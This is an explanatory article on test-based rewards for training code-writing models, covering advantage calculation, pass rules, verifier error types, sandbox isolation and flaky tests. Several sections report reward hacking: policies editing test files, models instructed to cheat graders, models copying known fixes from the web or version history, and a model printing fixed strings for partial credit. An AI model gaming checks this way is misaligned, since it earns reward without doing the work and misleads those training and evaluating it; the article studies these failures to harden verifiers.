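# Test execution as a reward for code-generating models: flaky outcomes, hidden tests, mutation scores and audits of false positives

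## How passing tests becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning scores a system's actions and uses a training algorithm to make high-scoring actions more likely. For a language model that writes software, the action is a program. A grading program runs the model's code against a set of tests and gives a reward if the tests pass, so nobody has to read the code. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write the kind of program that passed.

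The general name for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), which is a recipe for the later stages of training a language model. The established method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored answers with a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function for mathematics problems and for instructions that a program can confirm were followed. For code, the checking function runs tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write that this reward is appealing because it takes little computation, needs no human annotation, and has been widely assumed to be hard to game.

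Test results don't always show whether a program is correct. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so an incorrect program can pass. A correct program can also fail if a test is faulty or the machine stalls.

The *policy* is the model being trained. A *rollout* is one attempt by the policy at one task, from prompt to graded submission. The *verifier* is everything that turns a submission into a reward: the environment in which the code runs, the test suite, the grading program, and the rule for what counts as a pass.

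### From eight rollouts to one update

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of training into four steps. The policy writes several independent answers, or rollouts, to the same prompt. The verifier scores each one. The algorithm compares each score with the others in the group to give every rollout an *advantage*, which is positive if it did better than the others and negative if it did worse. A parameter update then raises the probability of rollouts with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Executing tests can be the slow part. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a training system that runs the code executor while other parts of the system are still generating rollouts, so that the processors do not sit idle.

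A widely used formula for the advantage comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, usually trains a second network, about the same size as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average reward instead.

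Take a group of eight, the size that several of the code experiments below use. Three rollouts pass and earn 1; five fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.375. The standard deviation, in the population form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out (divide by eight, not seven), is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each pass therefore gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each failure gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77. The same calculation for other outcomes gives:

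| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The policy therefore learns nothing from tasks it always solves or never solves. Some training recipes discard such groups.

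The adjacent rows show a side effect of the denominator. A lone pass among seven failures counts more than twice as much as a pass in a group with three passes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. One variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division for a similar reason. The division also means that a single mistaken verdict has the most effect in groups where nearly all the verdicts are the same.

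Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a 200-line program fails because of one wrong comparison operator, all of its tokens get −0.77.

### Three kinds of task

The simplest tasks ask for a single function. Their tests are assertions, lines of code that call the function and compare the result with a known value. For example, `median([3, 1, 2])` must equal 2. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, is a standard source. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP tasks, with groups of eight, and counted only 3.1 assertions per task on average. MBPP+, an extended version of the collection, has about 105 tests per task.

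Contest problems ask for a complete program that reads an input and prints an answer. Each test consists of an input file and an expected output file, and the grading program compares the submission's output with the expected output. Time limits matter because contest problems often have an obvious slow solution and a fast one that takes thought. The 17,000 contest problems in DeepSeek-R1's training data come with hidden tests, which the policy never sees but which affect its reward. These tests check speed as well as correctness.

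Repository tasks are closer to a programmer's everyday work. The policy gets a software project and a description of a reported problem, and it has to change the code to fix the problem. DeepSeek-R1's data include 8,000 of these tasks, drawn from GitHub issues, each with a buggy version of the code and unit tests, some or all of which fail on it. Such tasks usually come with the fix that the project's developers wrote, called the *gold patch*, which is used to sort the tests into two groups. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check that the problem is fixed. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after, so they check that the submission hasn't broken anything else. A submission has to pass both groups.

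All three need an *oracle*, a source for the expected results. The oracle is often a *reference solution*, a program that the task treats as correct. For repositories, the gold patch serves as the reference solution. If the reference solution gives the wrong output for some input, a test built from that output is wrong too.

### All of the tests, or a share of them

A pass rule turns the list of passes and failures from a test run into one number, the reward. The strict rule gives a reward of 1 if the program produces the expected output on every test and 0 otherwise. *RefineRL* (2026), which trains models on contest problems, describes this as the standard reward in reinforcement learning for code. An alternative rule sets the reward to the fraction of tests passed. *ExecVerify* (2026) uses it for the code-writing stage of its training, with eight rollouts per prompt.

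"Partial credit" can mean different things. Suppose a suite has ten tests and a program fails only the fourth. The strict rule gives a reward of 0, and the plain fraction gives 0.9. The "linear" reward in *RefineRL* counts only the tests before the first failure, so it gives 0.3, and the paper's preferred squared version gives 0.09. Both *RefineRL* rewards therefore depend largely on the order of the tests, which doesn't affect the plain fraction.

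The case for partial credit follows from the table of advantages. On a hard task, all eight rollouts may fail the full suite. The strict rule then gives every rollout zero advantage, so the update has no signal to learn from. If one rollout passes six tests and the others four, the fraction rule still ranks them. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the fraction rule leaves far fewer groups with zero advantage. But when they trained Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, on contest problems, the model trained under the fraction rule could solve fewer problems than the one trained under the strict rule.

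Their explanation is that most tests are easy. On 53% of the problems in TACO, a contest dataset, more than 90% of the tests were each passed by over 80% of the untrained model's programs. In a suite with eighteen easy tests and two hard ones, for example, seven rollouts might pass only the easy tests and score 0.90. An eighth might fail two easy tests but pass a hard one that no other rollout passes, scoring 17 out of 20, or 0.85. Its advantage is then negative, so training pushes the policy away from the only attempt that made progress on the hard tests.

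*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports a milder result. Models learned faster early on with fraction-based rewards and finished slightly ahead when given one try per problem, but the strict rule did better with several tries. The two rewards differed in whether the model could solve a task at all on only 97 training tasks. The two papers used different models, which may be why one found a loss on single tries and the other a small gain. Neither found that rewarding the plain fraction of tests passed expands the set of problems a model can solve.

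Partial credit can also reward programs that don't attempt the problem. *Agnostics* (2025), a project on training models in less common programming languages, tried a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but printed the wrong answer. The model learned to get this reward, and many of its programs printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem.

Under the strict rule, one bad test is enough to ruin a task. If one of a hundred expected outputs is wrong, every correct program fails and earns 0. Under the fraction rule, the same bad test lowers every correct program's reward by 0.01, so their ranking against one another does not change.

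### Wrong verdicts and how to count them

Under the strict rule every verdict is either an acceptance or a rejection, so the possible mistakes are easy to list. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compare the verifier that training uses with a hypothetical perfect one that always knows whether the answer is right. A *false positive* is a wrong submission that the verifier accepts. A *false negative* is a correct submission that it rejects. Here are invented figures for 1,000 submissions:

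| | Correct submissions | Wrong submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 380 | 90 (false positives) |
| Verifier rejects | 20 (false negatives) | 510 |
| Total | 400 | 600 |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong submissions that the verifier accepts, 90 out of 600, or 15%. The false-negative rate is the share of correct submissions that it rejects, 20 out of 400, or 5%. *Youden's index*, J, combines these rates by subtracting the acceptance rate of wrong submissions from that of correct ones. In the example, J is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, the verifier is no better than chance because it accepts correct and wrong programs equally often, and below zero it accepts wrong programs more often than correct ones.

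J appears directly in the training signal. A correct submission earns 0.95 on average here and a wrong one earns 0.15, so the expected difference in reward is J. Rad and colleagues show that after GRPO's normalization, the expected gap in advantage is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the thousand submissions were all answers to one prompt, the gap would be about 1.60, against 2.04 with a perfect verifier. The training signal still points in the right direction, but it is weaker. This derivation assumes that the verifier's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the submission is correct.

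The false-positive rate, which is the share of *wrong* submissions that pass, is easy to confuse with the share of *rewards* that go to wrong programs. The latter is 90 out of 470 in the table, or 19%, and depends heavily on how good the policy is. Suppose both error rates stay the same but the tasks are harder, so that only 100 of 2,000 rollouts are correct. The verifier then accepts 95 correct programs and 285 wrong ones, so three quarters of the rewards go to wrong code, even though J is still 0.80. Published figures use both denominators. Zhang's "leakiness" score for a task, for instance, is the share of *passing* programs that fail a larger test suite.

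### Errors that vary and errors that stay

The table doesn't show whether the verifier's errors would recur on another run, which matters at least as much as the counts. If a correct program fails because another job on the machine used up the memory, it will probably pass the next time. But if a `median` function gives wrong results for lists of even length, and every assertion in the suite uses a list of odd length, the function will pass on every run, whichever machine it runs on.

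Mistakes of the memory kind are *random errors*. Each run draws a new outcome, so running the tests several times can reduce them. The `median` mistake is a *persistent error*, which recurs whenever the policy submits the same program. Repeating the tests does not help, and the remedy is a better test. Zhang stresses that the false positives of real test suites are mostly persistent, while studies of noisy rewards have usually simulated errors by flipping verdicts at random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) redraws such flips during training in its main experiments, and lists robustness to persistent biases among the things it does not establish.

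Error rates don't show whether a verifier's mistakes are random or systematic. Suppose verifier A accepts any wrong program with probability 0.15, drawn anew at each submission, while verifier B always accepts a fixed 15% of wrong programs and always rejects the rest. On a large enough batch of different programs, A and B produce the same table and the same J. But a policy that finds a wrong program B accepts can resubmit it for the full reward every time, whereas resubmitting a wrong program to A earns an average of 0.15 of the full reward per attempt. B's measured false-positive rate can also rise during training, because the policy can shift towards the wrong programs that B accepts.

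Egashira and colleagues define the two kinds of error slightly differently. They call an error random if, given whether the answer is right, it is independent of the task and of what the policy wrote, and systematic if it depends on them. For most purposes the two definitions classify errors the same way, but they differ on a correct program that runs close to the time limit. It passes on an idle machine and fails on a busy one, so its verdict varies from run to run, and repeating the test helps as long as most runs finish in time. But the error is systematic under Egashira and colleagues' definition because it affects only slow programs, and a policy can learn to avoid it by writing faster code.

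## Running untrusted code and turning the result into a score

When a policy finishes a repository task, it leaves a project folder with some edited files. The verifier has to turn that folder into a reward, and a mistake at any step can change the verdict. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon does this. The Sandman system supplies Amazon's training jobs with *sandboxes*, isolated environments in which a program can run without disturbing the rest of the machine. In two weeks of October 2026, it created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs.

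### From edited files to a reward

Grading one submission takes seven steps:

1. The grading program starts a clean sandbox from the task's *image*, a saved file system with the project and all the software it needs.
2. It applies the submission. For a repository task this is a *patch*, a list of changes to the original code.
3. It installs the trusted tests, which overwrite any versions that the policy edited.
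4. It runs the tests under time and memory limits, often without a network connection.
5. It reads the results, usually from a report that lists each test and its outcome.
6. It applies the pass rule to get a reward.
7. It destroys the sandbox.

The clean start matters because installed packages, background processes and system settings can survive after the changes to a project's files are undone. Amazon's service can reuse a grading sandbox, but only after comparing it with a record of its original state. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 repository tasks, a fresh sandbox was needed after only 8 of 64,199 such comparisons. On SWE-Gym, another collection, one was needed after 23.7% of comparisons, often because building the project had left changed files behind.

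If a training job stops waiting for a sandbox while the cluster is still creating it, the sandbox can start up with nothing to use or delete it. In one of Amazon's stress tests, 5,904 sandboxes remained until the job shut down.

Before training, Yan and colleagues also check that each task's reference patch passes and that an empty patch fails. The empty patch passed on two SWE-bench Verified tasks, so a policy could have earned the full reward on those tasks without changing anything.

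### Five outcomes instead of two

The pseudocode below returns a status, and a separate function can then decide what each status is worth.

```
function grade(task, submission):
    box = none
    try:
        box = create_sandbox(task.image, task.limits)
        if not box.apply(submission):
            return TEST_FAILURE        # patch does not fit the code
        box.install(task.trusted_tests)
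        run = box.run(task.test_command)

        if run.exceeded_time_limit:    return TIMEOUT
        if run.report_is_incomplete:   return CRASH
        if run.all_required_passed:    return PASS
        return TEST_FAILURE
    on sandbox_error:                  # machine, image, network
        return INFRASTRUCTURE_FAILURE
    finally:
        if box exists: destroy(box)
```

Under the strict rule, every status except a pass scores 0, so a correct program that meets an infrastructure failure becomes a false negative. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, the three correct programs each had an advantage of +1.29. If the sandbox fails for one of them and it scores 0, its advantage drops to −0.58, the same as that of the wrong programs, and training pushes the policy away from a correct solution. The two remaining passes rise to +1.73. If the algorithm instead excludes the rollout whose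 sandbox failed, the two passes get +1.58, the five wrong programs get −0.63, and the excluded program has no effect.

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *LEGO-RL*, a training framework from Huawei. They trained one model inside three coding agents and excluded 2.4% to 7.1% of the attempts, depending on the agent. Amazon's trainer first repeats the grading and, if there is still no verdict, samples a new attempt from the policy.

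Collapsing the statuses also makes problems harder to diagnose. In one of the Huawei runs, the reward on validation tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150. The recorded reasons for stopping showed that only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the tests, because the task setup was failing. Without those records, the drop would have looked like a worsening policy. Similarly, if all eight programs for one task crash before the first test, the cause is more likely to be the image than the policy.

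Researchers disagree about how to score timeouts. Du and colleagues exclude attempts that run past the overall time limit. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a training system from the data company Snowflake, gives them whatever the tests award, which is 0 for an unfinished attempt. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who describe the system, argue that an attempt that runs out of budget was a real attempt, and 0 describes it correctly. They reserve a reward of −1 for invalid output, such as a malformed command or a response that breaks off in the middle. A slow program and an overloaded machine can produce the same timeout, so excluding timeouts spares some slow programs a penalty they deserve, while scoring them 0 penalizes some good programs that ran on an overloaded machine.

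### Containers, gVisor, microVMs and full virtual machines

Nobody reads the policy's code before it runs, so the sandbox has to contain whatever the code does. Sandbox types differ mainly in how they treat the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and the network.

A *container* gives a program its own file system and resource limits but shares the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug therefore affects every container on the host. Amazon uses ordinary containers for its training sandboxes, and Yan and colleagues don't claim that these would stop a malicious program from attacking other containers.

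gVisor adds a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, which intercepts the code's requests to the operating system. The code then has much less contact with the real kernel. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for training.

A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and very little virtual hardware. Malicious code would have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that Amazon's cloud and commercial sandbox providers such as E2B and Vercel use Firecracker, a microVM system, to run customers' code.

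A full virtual machine imitates a complete computer. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the sandbox platform of the AI company DeepSeek, which uses full virtual machines only for tasks that need a particular operating system or a mobile device's software. Most of DeepSeek's sandboxes are containers and microVMs. Training the company's V4.1 model required millions of sandboxes at once, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

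| Type | Kernel | Start-up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Shared with the host | 1.5 to 2.5 seconds in Amazon's test, with cluster scheduling | Low overhead |
| gVisor | Second kernel in software | Faster than microVMs, according to Tencent | Slower system calls; runs on ordinary rented machines |
| MicroVM | Its own | Low hundreds of milliseconds to boot; 0.08 seconds from a snapshot | More memory than a container; needs physical servers or nested virtualization |
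| Full virtual machine | Its own, on complete virtual hardware | Usually the slowest | Highest overhead |

The start-up column doesn't give a clear ranking. According to DeepSeek's platform description, microVMs start more slowly than containers, but in Amazon's test a microVM system was about twenty times faster than the quickest container system. The microVM system restored a snapshot of a small machine that was already running, while the container systems went through a cluster's scheduler and network setup to create larger sandboxes. Downloading the task image can take longer than either process. With images of 1.3 to 8.4 gigabytes, Amazon's containers took a median of 17.4 seconds to create if the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds if it already had a copy.

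Stronger isolation can also change test results. gVisor imitates the Linux kernel, and a correct program can fail where the imitation is incomplete. One project's tests failed because gVisor lacked an operation for copying part of a file. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 test cases under both gVisor and plain containers. At first, 85.18% passed under gVisor and 86.78% in containers. After Tencent's engineers repaired the differences they found, 86.91% passed under gVisor. About half of the roughly 13% that fail either way come from one dataset that Tencent's own test framework did not yet handle properly, so not all of them are broken tasks.

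### What the choice of sandbox costs

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared single containers, containers on a cluster, cloud virtual machines and a commercial hosted sandbox. They ran the same fixed command sequences on each, 100 times per configuration. The *cold-start latency*, the time from requesting a new sandbox to running the first command, varied by up to 110-fold. The hosted sandbox was the fastest and the cloud virtual machine the slowest.

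That ratio comes from light workloads, where start-up accounts for nearly all of the measured time. When the task included downloading a repository, applying a patch and running tests, the gap between the same two systems shrank to about 1.9-fold. For attempts with 150 actions, the fastest option took 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5. A million such attempts would take 6,495 worker-hours on the fastest and 11,811 on the slowest, a 1.8-fold difference. All five authors work at Daytona, a company that sells hosted sandboxes, so an independent replication would be useful.

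The projection leaves out the time spent on the model's writing and on grading. Du and colleagues' measurements include both. In their data, an average attempt lasted 920 seconds, of which the agent's own work took 91%, setting up the sandbox about 2% and running the tests about 4%. A difference of 19 seconds would be roughly 2% of such an attempt. Half of all test runs finished within about 4 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes.

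Amazon tested whether faster sandboxes speed up training. Keeping spare sandboxes ready cut the typical wait before grading from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but reserved almost two and a half times as much processor time. Three pairs of training runs showed no lasting speed-up. These systems are asynchronous, so other attempts continue while one waits.

Sandboxes cost only 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the graphics processors in three groups of training runs reported by Yan and colleagues. Liu and colleagues compared September 2026 list prices for a 70-hour run with room for 252 sandboxes at a time. Renting machines and sharing them among the sandboxes would cost about $1,700, while commercial sandbox services would charge between $3,500 and $14,700 to reserve the full resources throughout. Sharing machines relies on the sandboxes not all needing their maximum resources at once. When they do, memory or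 processor shortages can make test outcomes vary.

### Why the grader needs its own environment

Even a strong sandbox protects only the host from the policy's code, not the tests if they run in the same sandbox where the policy has been working. The policy may have changed the test files, the libraries they use, or the program that reports the results. Some changes are legitimate, since programmers often edit tests when they fix a bug. Others are *tampering*, which earns the reward by changing how the verifier measures the work. Before Huawei's team added defences, they saw policies edit test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%.

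The remedy is to grade in a second sandbox that the policy never accesses. It contains the trusted tests and receives only the policy's files that the task asks for. The second sandbox also needs its own access control. In an earlier version of Amazon's service, an unrelated program on the cluster could send commands to sandboxes. Yan and colleagues note that such access to a grading sandbox could have changed a reward.

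Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much separation helps. They first asked three leading models to get full marks on 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. A language model judged that they had succeeded by cheating on 409 of the tasks (22%). Because the models were told to cheat, the 22% measures how many tasks they could cheat on, not how often a policy would cheat unprompted.

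The team then built an automatic repair process. It starts by moving the grader to its own sandbox. One model, the hacker, reads the verifier's code and looks for a way to cheat. Another, the fixer, repairs the verifier or shortens the list of files that the grader receives. The process accepts a repair only if a review finds that it hasn't weakened the task, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh attempt at the task succeeds. The hacker then attacks the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

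"Weak-to-strong" refers to the choice of models. On 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, a weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) did the repairs and three stronger models attacked the result. These are the success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5, the most successful attacker:

| | Original grader | Separate grader | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
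| Cheating with a list of published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Running the verifier in a separate sandbox defeats most of the published exploits, but it hardly hinders an attacker who can read the verifier's code and look for wrong outputs that the checks accept. No sandbox will prevent that. Separation also fails if the verifier receives too many of the policy's files. In one task, the first separated version copied the policy's whole project folder into the new sandbox, so the policy's files could still displace the real checks. The repair process changed it to copy only the file that the task was about.

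When the team collected a batch of attacks and repaired everything at once, with the same safeguards, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts with the verifier's code, against 63.1% after the repeated rounds. Without the safeguards, the repairs blocked a few more attacks, but honest success fell from 91.2% to 71.2%, so many of the extra repairs would have turned false positives into false negatives. In one case, a fresh attempt exposed a mistake in a proposed repair, which accepted all 11 known solutions but left out a file that a new, equally valid solution needed.

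Zeng and colleagues haven't yet trained a model on the repaired tasks. Their results come from models told to cheat, and it is still unknown whether training against the repaired verifiers produces better policies.

### Answers left in the environment

A separate grader cannot distinguish a fix that the policy worked out from one that it found. Most repository tasks come from public projects whose developers fixed the bug years ago. That fix is on the public internet and may also be in the project's version history. If the policy copies it from either place, the patch passes every test because it is the reference solution.

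Whether this counts as a false positive depends on the definition. The code is correct, but the reward is supposed to make the policy better at fixing bugs. Here it makes the policy better at looking up answers, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

The coding-tool company Cursor measured the effect on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks. As Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), a model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without seeing whether they had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix. Of all 731 attempts, 57% had found the fix on the web and 9% in the project's history. Cursor then hid the history and blocked network access except to approved package sources. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7%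 to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain cautions that the size of the gap depends on the prompt.

Liu and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on the same benchmark, with an open model of 27 billion parameters and 60 trials per setting. With history and network open, the model resolved 39 tasks, 19 of them using a retrieved answer. With both closed, it resolved 30 and retrieved no answers. The number of resolved tasks fell by only nine, so the model could apparently solve about half of the tasks on which it had looked up the answer, although the estimate is rough with so few trials. The drop in score therefore understates how often the model retrieves answers. In training, all 19 retrievals would have earned a full reward, even on tasks the model could have solved by itself.

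Reinforcement then makes models look up answers more often. In one of Liu and colleagues' training runs, which left the version history in place, the share of attempts that looked at versions beyond the current one rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. They estimate that this added 0.30 to the average reward. Closing off the environment and rerunning the test can correct a benchmark score, but a policy that has learned to look up answers needs retraining.

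Some tests fail in a closed environment because they need the network. Liu and colleagues had to drop nine of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for this reason, and eight more for unrelated defects. Yan and colleagues ran the reference patches for the same 500 tasks under different conditions, and the verdict changed for 15 tasks, 11 of them when the network was off. If such tasks stay in the training set, they produce persistent false negatives. Du and colleagues avoid some of these by packing everything the tests need into the image in advance. They also restore the project's history before grading because some tests depend on it.

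### The grading program has bugs too

The same papers describe plenty of bugs in the code that starts sandboxes, reads reports and hands out rewards. An earlier version of Amazon's service could misread a status message that arrived in two pieces and report a failed command as successful. Its records don't show how often this happened. In a separate check, six sandboxes labeled as having no internet access could all reach the internet, because only one modified version of the software enforced the label. In about 2.5% of the tasks that Huawei's team inspected, the grading code applied the reference patch itself, so the reward did not depend on what the policy had done. Snowflake's history removal once failed without an error message, and the team noticed only after 240 training steps. They now check that the history is gone, whatever the removal command reports.

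Engineers often find software bugs by *fuzzing*, or running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers, using submissions whose correctness is known in advance as inputs. It compares a verifier containing deliberate bugs with a stricter one on the same submissions, which requires no GPU or training run.

The weakest code verifier ran only the visible tests and accepted programs that printed the expected text without returning the right value. It passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the correct return value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to 0. This left no wrong programs in this set for two more checks, on the function's name and on endless loops, to reject.

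The tasks are toy problems, such as adding numbers, reversing a string or counting vowels. Ray planted the bugs and chose the kinds of wrong program, so the score of 0 shows only that the strict verifier handles the errors it was built for. The 100 programs include no correct ones, so the false-negative rate is unmeasured, and a verifier that rejected everything would also have scored 0. A second experiment partly fills this gap, using four tasks in the style of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The weak verifier accepted all 16 wrong programs and the strict one accepted none, while both accepted all four correct programs.

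The study is more useful as a method than as an estimate of how often real verifiers fail. It also illustrates how little information a search needs to find a bug. A random search through a fixed list of answer templates was run against a deliberately buggy checker for arithmetic answers, using only the rewards, without access to the checker's code. In 94 of 100 trials, the search found within two tries a wrong answer that the checker accepted. A policy in training gets the same feedback thousands of times.

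## Why the same code can pass once and fail the next time

The bugs that Ray planted give the same wrong verdict every time the same program comes back. Other errors come and go. If a policy passes a task in one rollout and fails it in the next, there are four possible reasons:

- The policy wrote different code. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two rollouts on one task seldom end with the same patch.
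- The submitted program is nondeterministic, which means that it can behave differently on the same input. It may use random numbers, for example.
- The test is flaky: it can both pass and fail on the same code. A test that depends on the time of day can do this.
- The infrastructure differed. Perhaps the second machine was short of memory, or a download failed.

If only the policy's code changed, both verdicts may be right. The other three reasons concern the verifier. A team can rule out the policy by saving a submission and grading the same files again. Any change in the verdict then comes from the program, the test or the infrastructure.

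Nondeterministic programs are hard to grade because some of them are correct even though their output varies. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing*, give the example of a web service that estimates a price by adding a small random number to a base value. A test that expects a specific total passes only when the same random number comes up again, even though the service works as intended. Such a failure is a false negative, and the remedy is a more tolerant test.

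If two parts of a program sometimes overwrite each other's data, the program is wrong and every pass is a false positive. An occasional failure can be the only sign of such a bug. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) examined how developers of open-source projects at the Apache Software Foundation had repaired flaky tests. About 24% of the repairs changed the program under test, and 94% of those fixed a real bug in it.

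### How much whole runs vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect of all four sources on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three models in each of two *scaffolds*, the programs that let a model read files and run commands. Each of the six combinations attempted the 500 tasks ten times at each of two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

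The share of solved tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the configuration. For instance, Qwen3-32B in one scaffold averaged 23.9%, with single runs between 21.4% and 26.4%. The standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points, so a team would need about nine runs per model to reliably detect a two-point improvement, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

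Averaging over 500 tasks hides most of the variation on individual tasks. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt in the same scaffold. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. So on about 37% of the tasks, it passed on some attempts and failed on others.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not help. The model should then always pick the most likely token, but the software that runs it can round numbers differently depending on how it groups requests and divides the work between processors. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0 to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. In one attempt, it then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other, it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

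The verifier was right both times in that pair, but the study can't show how often it was wrong. Each attempt produced its own patch, and Bjarnason and colleagues did not measure how much the verdict varies when the patch stays the same. They name the environment as one source of randomness but don't estimate how much it contributes. Reading the 2.2 to 6.0 points as verifier noise would therefore be a mistake.

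Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, come closer to isolating the verifier. While preparing tasks for a training experiment, they ran each task's reference patch three times in separate sandboxes. The code was identical, so the policy could not have caused any differences in the results. The test results disagreed on 6.8% of candidate tasks from SWE-Gym and 9.4% of those from SWE-rebench, another collection of repository tasks. The rate in ordinary training could be higher or lower, because Li and colleagues also changed the random seeds and shuffled the order of the tests, which provokes some failures that ordinary grading would avoid, but three runs will miss most tests that fail once in a thousand times.

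### What makes a test flaky

Most of the evidence on causes comes from software engineering and predates coding agents. Luo and colleagues classified 161 repairs to flaky tests from 2014 or earlier, mostly in Java projects. In 45% of them the test had not waited properly for something to finish, in 20% parallel threads had interfered with each other, and in 12% the result depended on the order in which the tests ran.

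In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) found a different mix of causes. They ran the tests of 22,352 Python projects 400 times each and saw 0.86% of the tests both pass and fail. Of these flaky tests, 59% depended on test order, 28% failed because of the infrastructure, and 13% had other causes, mainly network access and randomness. The mix differs partly because Gruber and colleagues shuffled the tests in half of their runs, which exposes order problems that developers may never notice, whereas Luo and colleagues could count only problems that somebody had fixed.

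A test can pass once and fail the next time because it waits a fixed time for something that sometimes takes longer. A test for HBase, a database, started a server, paused for two seconds and then checked that the server was online. If the server took three seconds to start, the test failed. A longer pause makes this failure rarer, and waiting until the server signals that it is ready removes the problem.

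Concurrency problems arise when threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, use the same data. Hive, a system for querying large datasets, stopped with an error if one thread happened to change a table of settings while another was reading through it.

Tests that share files or memory can pass or fail depending on the order in which they run. One test for the data-storage system Hadoop wrote a file that several others read. The developers assumed that test would run first, but the test framework did not guarantee it. If a verifier runs only some of a project's tests and leaves out the one that writes the file, the tests that read it fail every time.

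Code that uses random numbers can fail a test that overlooks an unlikely outcome. A Python library for card games had a test that shuffled a deck and checked that the top card had changed. A correct shuffle occasionally leaves the same card on top, and then the test fails.

Hash order is a less visible kind of randomness. Python stores each member of a set according to a number computed from it, called its *hash*. For text, Python normally picks a new random seed for computing hashes every time it starts. A test that turns a set of names into a list and expects a fixed order can therefore pass in one process and fail in the next. Set order, hash seeds and time zones accounted for most of the SWE-Gym tasks on which Li and colleagues saw disagreement.

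A test's result can depend on when it runs. Rafi, Sumon and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures*, describe a test that saved the same settings twice and compared the results, including a timestamp in whole seconds. It passed if both saves fell within the same second. When they added a two-second delay between the saves, it failed every time. Time zones can cause similar failures. A test that compares a local date with one in universal time can pass in the afternoon and fail around midnight.

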